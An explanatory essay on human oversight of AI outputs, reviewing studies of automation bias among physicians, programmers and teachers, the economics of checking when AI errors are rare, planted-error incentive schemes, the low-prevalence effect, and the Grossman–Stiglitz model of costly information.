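The mistakes a model makes naturally may be easier or harder to spot than the ones researchers pick. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology on natural mistakes. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then could change their answers after seeing an answer and cited sources from CORA, an assistant that searches medical literature. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

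The disagreements show how the physicians used the advice:

| | Decisions | Physician ended up right | Physician ended up wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Physician wrong at first, CORA right | 171 | 110 | 61 |

The physicians gave up a right answer for wrong advice in 35% of the cases where they could have done so, and failed to accept right advice in 36%. Because CORA was right in most of the disagreements, they lost far more correct answers by sticking with their own answer (61) than by deferring (17). If average accuracy were the only goal, it would be better for these physicians to defer more.

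Most of the deference occurred when physicians thought a cited source supported CORA's wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether each cited source supported CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong, physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The physicians' own ratings define these groups, so the comparison can't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. A physician who was already wavering may have read the sources generously. Opening a cited source is supposed to be a check on the AI's answer, but here the AI had chosen the sources.

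Explaining an AI's recommendations may not stop people from accepting wrong ones. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions from language models, describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations of the recommendations did not eliminate the effect.

Pathologists appear to resist wrong advice better. A randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that pathologists made a harmful switch to a wrong AI answer in 12 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2%. However, the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, and among those 120 the rate is 10%. This still excludes cases where the pathologist would have made the same mistake unaided and the AI confirmed it.

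*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also measures these errors as a share of all cases. Medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they gave up a correct judgement to follow wrong advice. They changed sides 67 times in total, so over half of their changes were for the worse. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but when they happened, it made the experts' estimates less accurate.

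### Checking at work

Outside experiments, researchers usually don't know which outputs were wrong, so they have to ask people about their habits or look at logs. For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Melbourne and KPMG report, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who use AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The 66% includes employees who skipped checking once as well as those who never check. Because these figures count people instead of outputs, they can't be used to calculate v.

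The interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* show what light checking involves. One person asked an agent to build something, looked at a few functions, and carried on without reading the rest of the code. Another read little of an agent's work unless something had visibly failed. A third became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist. People also approved commands or repeatedly told the agent to fix a problem without evaluating anything, and they would look like attentive supervisors in an activity log.

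The researchers then tested 36 programmers under controlled conditions. Each programmer completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke one of the stated requirements but passed the tests that came with it. The researchers warned in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functions. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results, and left the other 43 in the code they submitted. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

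Time spent on a task was a better indicator than confidence of whether programmers fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Halfway through, the researchers showed the programmers how well their earlier solutions had worked, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of that improvement.

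A visible failure also seemed to make programmers more careful, but only until the next task with correct code. When the task just before the hidden defect had ended in an obvious error, they caught 12 of 24 defects. When a task with correct code came between the error and the defect, they caught 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in task difficulty.

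### People who listen too little

In some experiments, people ignored AI advice that would have helped them. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 180 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own readings. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same image, so they were too confident when the two agreed.

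*AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which help from a language model improved doctors' diagnoses, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But the doctors and the AI together did not clearly beat the AI alone. They should have done better than the AI alone if the doctors had more reliably followed good advice and rejected bad advice.

A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight will reject some correct readings, which wastes time and may harm patients, but can still object when the AI is wrong. The raters who had AI help in Shi and colleagues' study gave it too much weight. An organisation could have both problems at once, as the physicians in Chanda's study did.

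People may also treat an AI differently from a human colleague who makes the same mistake. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a grade of 5 out of 10 that was always wrong. A checklist showed which parts of the student's answer were correct, so the fair grade was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, making the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too generous. Each teacher was randomly told that either a colleague or an AI had given the grade.

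When the grade the teachers were shown was too harsh, their own grades missed the fair one by an average of 1.39 points if they believed the harsh grade came from a colleague, and 1.59 if they believed it came from an AI. Adjusting for differences between the teachers widened the gap to 0.30 points, or 22% of the average error in the colleague group. When the grade they were shown was too generous, the label made no statistically significant difference.

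Most of the deference in this experiment was therefore not specific to AI. Even when the harsh grade was attributed to a colleague, the teachers' average error was nearly half the size of the original three-point mistake. The AI label increased the error somewhat, and only in one direction. The teachers' stated opinions would not have predicted this increase, because on average they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade students. Goulas and colleagues found the clearest effect among younger teachers and those most confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain.

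### What planted errors can show about ordinary use

Planting errors at random lets an experimenter show that wrong advice causes wrong decisions, which a survey can't do. It also produces enough errors to study. In the lung pathology trial, the AI was wrong in only 120 of more than 5,000 readings, whereas Shaw and Nave could make the assistant wrong half the time.

But the share of outputs that become escaped errors also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose people accept 80% of wrong answers. If the AI errs half the time, as in Shaw and Nave's experiments, 40% of all outputs become escaped errors. If it errs 2% of the time, 1.6% do. Newspaper reports that people "follow wrong AI advice 80% of the time" are easy to misread as claims that escaped errors are as common as in the first case.

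The acceptance rate may depend on how often the AI is wrong. Feedback made people more sceptical in the experiments because it kept exposing mistakes. A user whose AI errs once in 50 answers sees few mistakes and has less reason to look for them. If so, the experiments underestimate how readily people accept a rare error. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test advice that is usually right.

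Other features of the experiments also raise the estimates. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, and Jones and colleagues excluded people who admitted looking things up. Those rules keep outside information from affecting the results, but they also prevent most kinds of checking, so participants could only reason about the answer they were given. At home, someone who doubts a chatbot's claim about a film can search for a picture. The experiments also used small payments or none, and a participant earning a few cents has less to lose than a physician or an engineer. Marcoccia and colleagues did not forbid outside searches, but they did not record them, so they can't tell whether the people who overrode the AI had looked elsewhere.

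For these reasons, the studies of professionals facing realistic errors are a better guide to workplace oversight, even though they are smaller. The acceptance rate for wrong outputs was 35% in dermatology and 61% in programming. The dermatology figure covers only physicians who had already worked out the right answer themselves, so they could compare the AI's answer with their own. The programmers usually started with the agent's code, as many reviewers now do.

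### Whether deference is rising

These results suggest that deference is often high. Students in the 1999 study followed a faulty cockpit aid about 65% of the time, and people solving puzzles in the 2026 study followed a faulty chatbot 80% of the time. But the studies used different tasks, machines and ways of counting, so the gap between these figures doesn't show that deference is growing.

The effect of experience with one system is a little clearer. One interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* checked an AI's work at first and stopped once it seemed to be doing well. The rise in automatic approvals among experienced users of Anthropic's programming agent is consistent with that habit. In contrast, Jones and colleagues found that reliance tended to be high from the first conversations and fell when people saw evidence of mistakes. The same person could show both patterns, trusting a new assistant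 immediately, becoming wary after an error, and relaxing again when no more errors appear.

By contrast, Gillespie and colleagues found that trust in AI had fallen since 2022 in the 17 countries they surveyed both times, even as more people used it. But less trust need not mean more checking, since the Greek teachers distrusted AI grading and still let harsh AI grades stand. And if people use AI for more of their work while accepting the same share of its wrong answers, they will accept more errors unless the AI's error rate falls enough to compensate. To measure a change in deference itself, researchers would have to show the same wrong answers to comparable groups every year, with the same freedom to look things up.

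## Why checking stops paying when errors are rare

A reviewer who approves an AI's answer without testing it may be biased, or may have judged correctly that a check would take more effort than it was worth. An approval log looks the same either way, but the remedies differ. Training might help someone who trusts the AI too much. Someone who has decided that checking isn't worth the effort will keep skipping it until the effort or the reward changes. Bankers seem to worry about both. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a survey that asked 230 US bank professionals to name the greatest human risk to their AI safety plans. The most common answers were automation bias (34%) and misaligned incentives (27%).

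### What one check is worth

A check saves money only when the output is wrong and the check reveals the error. If a wrong output causes a loss L, and a check costs c, the check is worth making when

p × q × L > c

Suppose a wrong output costs $1,000, a check takes $2 of somebody's time, and checks reveal half of all errors.

| AI error rate (p) | Value of a check to everyone affected | Value to a checker who bears a fifth of the loss |
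|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25 | $5 |
| 1% | $5 | $1 |
| 0.2% | $1 | $0.20 |

At an error rate of 1%, a $2 check prevents an average of $5 in losses across everyone affected, so it is well worth doing. But a checker who bears a fifth of the loss gains only $1 from it and has good reason to skip it. Checking 10,000 outputs would cost $20,000 and prevent $50,000 in losses, of which the checker would have borne only $10,000. At an error rate of 0.2%, the check prevents an average of only $1 in losses across everyone affected, so skipping it is the right decision.

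In this example, checks have a net benefit overall when the error rate is above 0.4%, but they benefit the checker only above 2%. Below 0.4%, deference is sensible. Between 0.4% and 2%, it is a failure of incentives, which training in critical thinking will not fix. Above 2%, a reviewer who still defers is acting against their own interests, and bias becomes a more likely explanation.

Because of the gap between the two thresholds, improving the AI can let more errors through. At an error rate of 2.1%, these checkers examine every output and miss errors in 1.05% of them. If the AI's error rate falls to 1.9%, checking is no longer worth the effort to them, so they stop, and the rate of missed errors rises to 1.9%. It doesn't return to its old level until the AI's error rate falls to 1.05%. Real reviewers differ in how much effort checking takes and how much they have at stake, so a whole workforce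 would probably stop checking more gradually.

Most people can also check partially, as can the workers in the model by Huang and colleagues. With the payoffs from their illustrative example, consider a worker with a verification ability of 1 and an execution efficiency of 0.5. When the AI is right 65% of the time, this worker does best to put in enough effort to detect 58% of its errors. At 90% accuracy, the worker does best to detect 21%, and above about 94%, not to verify at all. The employer has more at stake and counts less than a third of the worker's effort as a cost, so even at 95% accuracy it would want the worker to detect 60% of the errors.

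These calculations assume that the checker knows the error rate, but in practice people act on their estimate of it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how workers' misperceptions of an AI's ability affect their effort as the AI improves. A reviewer who thinks an AI errs once in 1,000 outputs, when it actually errs once in 50, may skip valuable checks even if their reasoning is otherwise sound.

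The time a check takes also varies widely. Patrick Hall, of the George Washington University School of Business, gave American Banker the example of an AI that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. When checking takes that long, it might not be worth fully checking every document even if the AI makes errors fairly often, though it might not be worth using the AI either.

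### The human–AI contracting paradox

An employer who can't see how much effort a reviewer makes has to pay for results rather than for each careful check. When the AI is right, approving its work unread produces the same result as approving it after a careful check. If the AI is rarely wrong, results therefore hardly depend on effort.

As an AI becomes more reliable, the pay needed to keep a person vigilant rises sharply. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human–AI contracting paradox. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, reports that even when human oversight would produce the best outcome, a rational manager might delay adopting the better AI, use it without oversight and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

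Other economists have reached similar conclusions. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, found that an organisation may invest less in making its AI reliable if it wants a human decision-maker to put in effort. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, modelled investment projects that combine human and AI work. In their model, a better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, so the firm has to pay more to make effort worthwhile.

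Bastani and Cachon's research also suggests softening the paradox by using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. In the earlier example, the error rate is 0.2% and checking everything wastes money. If all the errors fell in a tenth of the outputs, the error rate there would be 2%, and a check on one of those outputs would be worth $10 to everyone affected. Reviewers who could recognise that tenth would not need to check the rest. An AI with the same number of errors scattered unpredictably would be much harder to oversee.

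Some evidence suggests that people respond to AI quality in this way. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which 181 professional recruiters judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. Recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. The account does not show how much of this carelessness was a sensible saving of effort and how much was misplaced trust, but the worse decisions suggest that at least some recruiters relied on the AI more than they should have.

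Pay can change behaviour, but it can also have unwanted effects. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes overreliance mainly to systems that give people too little reason to verify or override the AI. Bonuses that varied dynamically improved the joint performance of people and AI, but they also increased mental load, reduced the number of tasks people completed, and sometimes led people to rely less on an AI that was clearly better than they were.

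### Why paying for accuracy becomes so expensive

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, work out how fast the necessary pay rises. In their model, a worker receives an AI's answer and chooses an effort level, e, between 0 and 1. Effort has a cost, c(e), which rises faster as effort increases. More effort also raises the catch rate, q(e), but by less and less, until the worker finds and corrects every error. A worker who makes no effort submits whatever the AI produced. The submitted answer is therefore right with probability

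1 − p(1 − q(e))

The employer sees which answers were right, but not the effort behind them. In the simplest case, the catch rate equals effort, so q(e) = e, effort costs e²/2, and the employer pays a reward R for each correct output. The worker's expected gain is then

R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2

An extra unit of effort brings in Rp and costs e, so the worker chooses e = Rp. To sustain an effort of 0.5, the employer has to set the reward at 0.5/p:

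| AI error rate | Reward per correct output | Average pay at effort 0.5 | Average pay for submitting the AI's answers unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 4.50 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 49.50 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 499.50 |

In every row, effort costs the worker 0.125 and raises average pay by 0.25. The rest of the pay rewards the worker for answers that the AI got right without help. As errors become rarer, the employer has to pay more of it to preserve the same small incentive.

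Yin and colleagues prove that whenever pay depends linearly on the number of correct outputs, average pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p to keep effort above any fixed minimum. Random spot checks don't lower the average cost, because an employer who examines a tenth of the outputs, and pays only for the correct ones among them, has to offer ten times the reward for each.

Their second theorem covers any pay rule that depends on accuracy and never pays less for an additional right answer. It gives a weaker lower bound on pay. For a risk-neutral worker, this bound grows in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p grows a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples. Pay must still rise without limit as the AI approaches perfection, but far more slowly.

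The proof of this second theorem requires a single pay rule to sustain effort at every possible error rate, so an employer who knows p can do better. Suppose p is 0.1%, and the employer pays 824 if all 1,000 outputs in a batch are right and nothing otherwise. A worker has a 37% chance of earning the bonus with no effort and a 61% chance with an effort of 0.5, which is the worker's most profitable choice. The employer then pays an average of about 0.50 per output instead of almost 500. But to know whether the worker has earned the bonus, the employer needs to find out whether all 1,000 outputs are right, which is the job it hired the worker to do.

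Fines would also avoid the problem, which depends on the model's assumption that pay can never be negative. At the same error rate, a fine of 500 for each escaped error would make an effort of 0.5 worthwhile, and a flat wage of 0.40 per task would cover the average fine and the effort. But a single fine would equal a worker's wages from 1,250 tasks. Few people would accept such a contract, though legal liability can have a similar effect on firms.

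### Planting errors on purpose

Yin and colleagues propose making errors more common for the worker who checks the AI. The employer deliberately makes the AI's answer wrong in a small, randomly chosen share of tasks and pays the worker a bonus for correcting it. Because the employer already knows the right answers to these tasks, it can judge the worker's performance without further checking.

In the simple case, the worker chooses effort e = ρb, where ρ is the share of tasks with planted errors and b is the bonus for correcting one. If the share is 5% and the bonus is 10, effort is 0.5. The worker then corrects half the planted errors and earns an average bonus of 0.05 × 0.5 × 10, or 0.25 per task. This average is the same whether the AI errs on 10% of ordinary tasks or 0.1%, because the real error rate isn't part of the calculation. Since the worker can't tell which tasks contain planted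 errors, they have to examine the ordinary ones with the same care.

Planted errors solve the problem of hidden effort, but the employer still has to apply the cost–benefit rule, because even cheap effort can cost more than the errors it prevents. At an error rate of 0.1%, a worker who catches half the real errors prevents one for every 2,000 ordinary tasks. The bonuses for those tasks, at 0.25 each, cost 500, so the scheme makes sense only if an error would do more than 500 in damage. The damage prevented also has to cover the cost of creating the planted errors and the time people spend on tasks whose answers are already known.

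Yin and colleagues tested their scheme using real survey and protein data and simulated workers. It needed a budget about 80% smaller than the alternatives did to produce an equally precise estimate on the survey data, and about 70% smaller on the protein data. It also outperformed them when the simulated workers valued money only 25% to 75% as much as the employer assumed. But these workers chose their effort by formula, so the tests can't show whether real people would respond the same way.

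Workers may learn to recognise the planted errors. Their effort then depends on how likely they think it is that an ordinary task has been tampered with. With a bonus of 10, a worker who puts this chance at 4% instead of 5% reduces effort from 0.5 to 0.4. At 1%, effort drops to 0.1, and a worker who can always spot the planted errors has no reason to examine anything else. Yin and colleagues simulated the mildest of these cases, and their scheme still did better than the alternatives.

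They suggest two ways to disguise planted errors. The employer can alter a correct AI output, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce mistakes the AI would never make. Or it can reuse genuine AI errors that people have corrected. Those look natural, but the collection contains only errors somebody noticed. If reviewers consistently miss some type of mistake, such as a plausible but false legal citation, that type will never enter the collection, and the bonus will reward people for finding the errors they already find. The collection may also become outdated when the developer replaces the model.

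The bonus is easy to cheat on yes-or-no questions. A worker who reverses all of the AI's answers will correct every planted error and earn an average of 0.50 per task with no effort, while making almost all the answers on real tasks wrong. This can't happen in the model because its workers are assumed to change an answer only after detecting an error. A real employer would also need to include some outputs known to be right and deduct pay from anyone who changes them.

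Planted errors are harder to use in the ratings that train language models, because there may be no right answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that two careful annotators can legitimately prefer different replies. They propose monitoring whether each annotator's own judgements are consistent with one another. That should expose people who click at random, which is how careless annotators behave in their model. It would be much less useful against an annotator who copies every answer from a chatbot, because those answers could be highly consistent.

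Airport baggage screening is the main practical precedent for planting errors. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, a system that many countries require, which inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. When screeners report the threat, they learn immediately that it was fake. Those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. The system's purpose so far has mainly been to train and monitor screeners, so its wide use is better evidence that planting errors is practical than that it helps people find real weapons.

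Airports can also plant test items more easily than most employers who use AI. Everyone agrees on what a gun is, and software can add one to an X-ray without changing the rest of the image. A convincing error in a legal memo may require changes to several paragraphs, and someone has to make sure the altered memo never reaches a client. Some advisers still recommend the method. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted by American Banker, suggests that banks periodically insert errors into AI outputs, record whether reviewers find them, and share the anonymous results with the team.

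### Missing rare errors despite trying

Even people who want to find every error tend to miss a larger share of them when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In the classic experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search artificial baggage images for tools among other everyday objects. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets the volunteers missed quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

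Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which mammographers read the same cancer cases in two settings. They missed 30% of the cancers when cancer was as rare as in ordinary screening, and 12% when it was common. Extremely rare targets are even harder to find. In a baggage-search game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

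In the escaped-error formula, the catch rate falls along with the AI's error rate, which reduces the benefit of a better AI but usually doesn't cancel it. Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, while the share of errors that reviewers miss rises from 12% to 30%, as it did for the mammographers. Escaped errors would fall from 1.2% of outputs to 0.3%, a fourfold improvement instead of tenfold. The lower catch rate also makes each check less valuable, which adds to the incentive problem.

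People miss rare targets partly because they need more evidence before reporting one. In their review *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain that observers remain about as able to tell targets from distractors, but become more inclined to answer "absent". People may also stop searching sooner. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people's searches for rare and common targets, and attributed most of the missed rare targets to wandering attention.

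Feedback can make the effect stronger by confirming that almost everything people see is harmless. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on road hazards and cancerous cells in which people became reluctant to report rare targets only when they received feedback. Reviewers of AI outputs often never learn whether they were right, so the effect may be weaker for them. Also, most of the evidence comes from people searching images, and those who work through an argument or run a program may make different kinds of mistakes.

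Higher pay helps only to some extent. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that offering a larger reward for rare targets improved detection, but when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger influence. Many other remedies have failed to remove the effect. Becker and colleagues list attempts to show people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, record them on video, or make them wait before answering. Studies of having two people search have produced mixed results.

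Planted targets have worked better. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among L shapes, with a T present in 10% of the real trials. Adding 50 planted Ts to 250 real trials helped the students find more of the real Ts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a later experiment with two possible targets, T and O, planted targets raised the share of real targets found from 68% to 76%.

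When the researchers planted only one of the two letters, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the planted trials, but didn't inspect more shapes overall, which may explain the result. If the same applies to AI outputs, planting arithmetic slips in financial reports would help reviewers find arithmetic slips but do little to help them find invented sources. An employer would need to know what kinds of errors the AI makes before it could plant useful ones, and reviewers would get no better at finding a new kind of error.

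*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on labels for training AI. The experiment asked 290 users of DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images, to spot cancerous blood cells. These cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images. One image in three had a known answer, and users got feedback on those images. When 20% of the known images were cancerous, users missed between 35% and 40% of the cancerous cells among the unlabelled images. When the researchers increased that share to 50%, users missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

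Adding more people is not a reliable alternative. In laboratory data that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, 10% of cells were cancerous, and individuals missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average. Majority votes among seven people missed slightly more, because a typical voter was more likely to be wrong than right about a cancerous cell. In the field experiment, when only 20% of the known images were cancerous, the combined yes-or-no answers of nine users missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and AI models trained on those combined answers still missed 24%.

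A statistical correction worked much better. Other users gave a probability for each image instead of a yes-or-no answer, and the researchers used the known images to measure and correct the users' tendency to guess too low. After the correction, the combined judgements missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and had a false alarm rate of around 3%. People had noticed more than their yes-or-no answers showed, so some of the lost information could be recovered without extra effort from anyone.

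Doctors who supervise a diagnostic AI may have more trouble, because they have to notice when the system itself malfunctions. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment in which requiring physicians to make their own assessment did not improve their oversight. The paper suggests that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect malfunctions, since they can monitor results across many patients. A fault that affects one case in 500 might appear once a year in a single doctor's work but every day in a large hospital network's records.

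## The Grossman–Stiglitz model of costly information

A reviewer who skips a worthwhile check may leave most of the loss to somebody else. In financial markets, by contrast, a trader who finds a mistake in a share price can buy or sell the share and keep the profit. Traders therefore have a financial incentive to check prices, at least while there are mistakes to find.

The economists Grossman and Stiglitz examined how far this reward can go in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). They argued that prices can't keep reflecting everything research could reveal, because someone who paid for research would then know no more than someone who read the price for free, so nobody would pay. Prices also can't go on reflecting no research at all, because the first person to do some could make a profit.

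Grossman and Stiglitz argued that prices can fully reflect all available information, as efficient-market theorists had claimed they do, only if information is free. In their model, prices settle at "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which they are wrong by just enough for traders to recover the cost of the research that keeps prices from becoming less accurate.

### How a price reveals research

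Traders choose between a safe asset and a risky share. The share's eventual value, u, has two independent parts:

u = θ + ε

Before trading, anyone can pay a cost, C, for research that reveals θ, such as how many orders a firm has received. Nobody can learn ε in advance. Informed traders pay C, while uninformed traders see only the price but know from long experience how prices relate to later values.

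Every trader has the same risk aversion, a, which doesn't depend on wealth. If the safe asset pays no interest and the share's price is P, an informed trader buys this many shares:

(θ − P)/(a × variance of ε)

Suppose, for illustration, that θ and ε each have a standard deviation of $10, research costs $50, and a is 0.001, which means that a trader would pay about $5 to avoid betting $100 on a coin toss. Each informed trader then buys 10 shares for every dollar by which θ exceeds the price.

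If informed buying were the only thing that moved the price, uninformed traders could work out θ exactly. Grossman and Stiglitz prevent this by making the number of shares for sale vary at random and hiding it from the traders. Pálvölgyi and Venter (2015) point out in *Multiple Equilibria in Noisy Rational Expectations Economies* that random orders from people who trade for unrelated reasons would have the same effect. Let the supply have a standard deviation of 10 shares per trader.

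An uninformed trader who sees a high price can't tell whether the news is good or shares are scarce. Suppose 29% of traders are informed. For each extra dollar of θ, they add about 2.9 shares of demand per trader in the whole market. A shortage of 10 shares per trader therefore raises the price as much as $3.43 of good news. In general, if λ is the informed share, the price reveals only this combination:

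θ − (a × variance of ε/λ) × (supply − average supply)

The second term makes the first harder to infer from the price. This second term shrinks as λ grows, because more demand then responds to θ. Price informativeness is the squared correlation between the price and θ, so it is 1 if the price reveals θ exactly and 0 if the price reveals nothing about θ. With 29% of traders informed, price informativeness is 10²/(10² + 3.43²), or 0.895.

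### Why research pays less as more people do it

As more traders pay to become informed, the uninformed can infer more of that information from the price. The table shows the most a trader would pay for research for each proportion of informed traders. The last two columns repeat the calculation with twice as much variation in supply.

| Informed share | Informativeness, supply varies by 10 | Value of research | Informativeness, supply varies by 20 | Value of research |
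|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | $347 | 0 | $347 |
| 10% | 0.500 | $203 | 0.200 | $294 |
| 20% | 0.800 | $91 | 0.500 | $203 |
| 29% | 0.895 | $50 | 0.680 | $139 |
| 58% | 0.971 | $14 | 0.895 | $50 |
| 100% | 0.990 | $5 | 0.962 | $19 |

In the less noisy market, when 10% of traders are informed, research is worth more than the $50 it costs, so others start paying for it. When 58% are informed, it is worth only $14, so some of them stop. At 29%, it is worth exactly $50. Informed traders earn more from trading, but after paying for research they are no better off than the uninformed, so nobody gains by switching.

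Grossman and Stiglitz show that the two groups are equally well off when

e^(2aC) = (variance of u given the price)/(variance of u given θ)

The right-hand side compares the risk an uninformed trader faces with the risk that remains after research. Let r be the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε (this r has nothing to do with error correlation). The price leaves a fraction of θ's variance unexplained, equal to 1 minus informativeness, so the right-hand side is 1 + r(1 − informativeness). Rearranging gives the main result:

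price informativeness = 1 − (e^(2aC) − 1)/r

In the example, 2aC is 0.1 and r is 1, so informativeness is 1 − 0.105, or 0.895. If the cost of research halves to $25, informativeness rises to 0.949 and the informed share rises from 29% to 43%. Lower risk aversion also makes prices more informative, because informed traders take larger positions.

Better research also makes prices more informative, but it can reduce the number of traders who do it. Suppose the share's total variance stays the same while the learnable part grows from half of it to nine-tenths, so that r rises from 1 to 9. Informativeness rises to 0.988, yet the proportion of traders who are informed falls from 29% to 14%. Because less risk remains after research, each informed trader buys 50 shares per dollar of mispricing instead of 10, so fewer informed traders are needed. The number of informed traders is a poor measure of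 how informative the price is.

### More noise attracts more research

The formula for informativeness includes the cost of research, its quality and the traders' risk aversion, but not the amount of noise. But noisier supply makes prices less informative if the informed share stays fixed. In *Module 1*, lecture notes from Duke University, Jiang (2025) derives this for a version of the model in which each informed trader receives a slightly different signal. In the example, doubling the standard deviation of supply while 29% of traders are informed lowers informativeness from 0.895 to 0.680.

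But at that point research is worth $139 and still costs $50. More traders pay for it, and their trades make the price more informative again, until research is worth only $50. By then 58% of traders are informed and informativeness is back to 0.895. Grossman and Stiglitz call this exact offset a "remarkable result".

The same thing happens if informed traders leave. If half of those in the original market retired, informativeness would also fall to 0.680 and research would again be worth $139, which would attract replacements until the informed share returned to 29%. Even if up to 71% of traders never did research, the others could do all the research needed for equilibrium.

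This self-correction works only while some traders are still uninformed. In the example, everyone is informed once the standard deviation of supply reaches about 34 shares, and any further noise makes prices less informative. At 40 shares, informativeness is 0.862. The market also does not correct for a change in the cost of research. If research becomes permanently more expensive, fewer people do it and prices stay less informative.

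The correction also costs money. When noise doubles, twice as many people pay $50 each, and prices end up no more informative than before. Grossman and Stiglitz compare one equilibrium with another, so their result doesn't show how long the adjustment takes or how much damage bad prices do in the meantime.

### Why the model breaks down without noise

As noise shrinks towards zero, the share of informed traders shrinks with it, so the informativeness of prices doesn't change. If supply varies by one share per trader instead of 10, about 3% of traders are informed, and informativeness is still 0.895. Trade also shrinks, since almost everyone has the same information. Grossman and Stiglitz argue that if running a market has a fixed cost, the market will close for lack of trade before the noise is completely gone.

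With no noise, no equilibrium exists. If a tiny fraction of traders is informed, the price reveals θ exactly and research is worth nothing, so the informed stop paying for it. If nobody is informed, the price reveals nothing about θ and research is worth $347, so somebody starts paying. The value of research jumps from $347 to zero, so it never equals the $50 cost. If research cost more than $347, nobody would buy it, and the market could settle with everyone uninformed.

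Extra markets can cause the same problem. Suppose traders could also buy a security that pays $1 if the share does better than expected. An uninformed trader who saw both prices could tell whether a high share price reflected good news or scarce supply. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that an economy can't have a market for every possible risk, because prices would then reveal so much that no one would pay for research.

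Later economists have questioned whether markets need noise. Muendler (2005), in *The Existence of Informationally Efficient Markets When Individuals Are Rational*, traces the breakdown of equilibrium without noise to the assumption of infinitely many traders, each too small to affect what the price reveals. With a finite number, a trader considering whether to buy information knows that the price will reveal it to everyone, and that otherwise nobody will have it. If the information also helps people decide how much to save, one trader may buy it and so inform everyone. If traders can choose only between the share and the safe asset, nobody buys the information, but the market still reaches an equilibrium.

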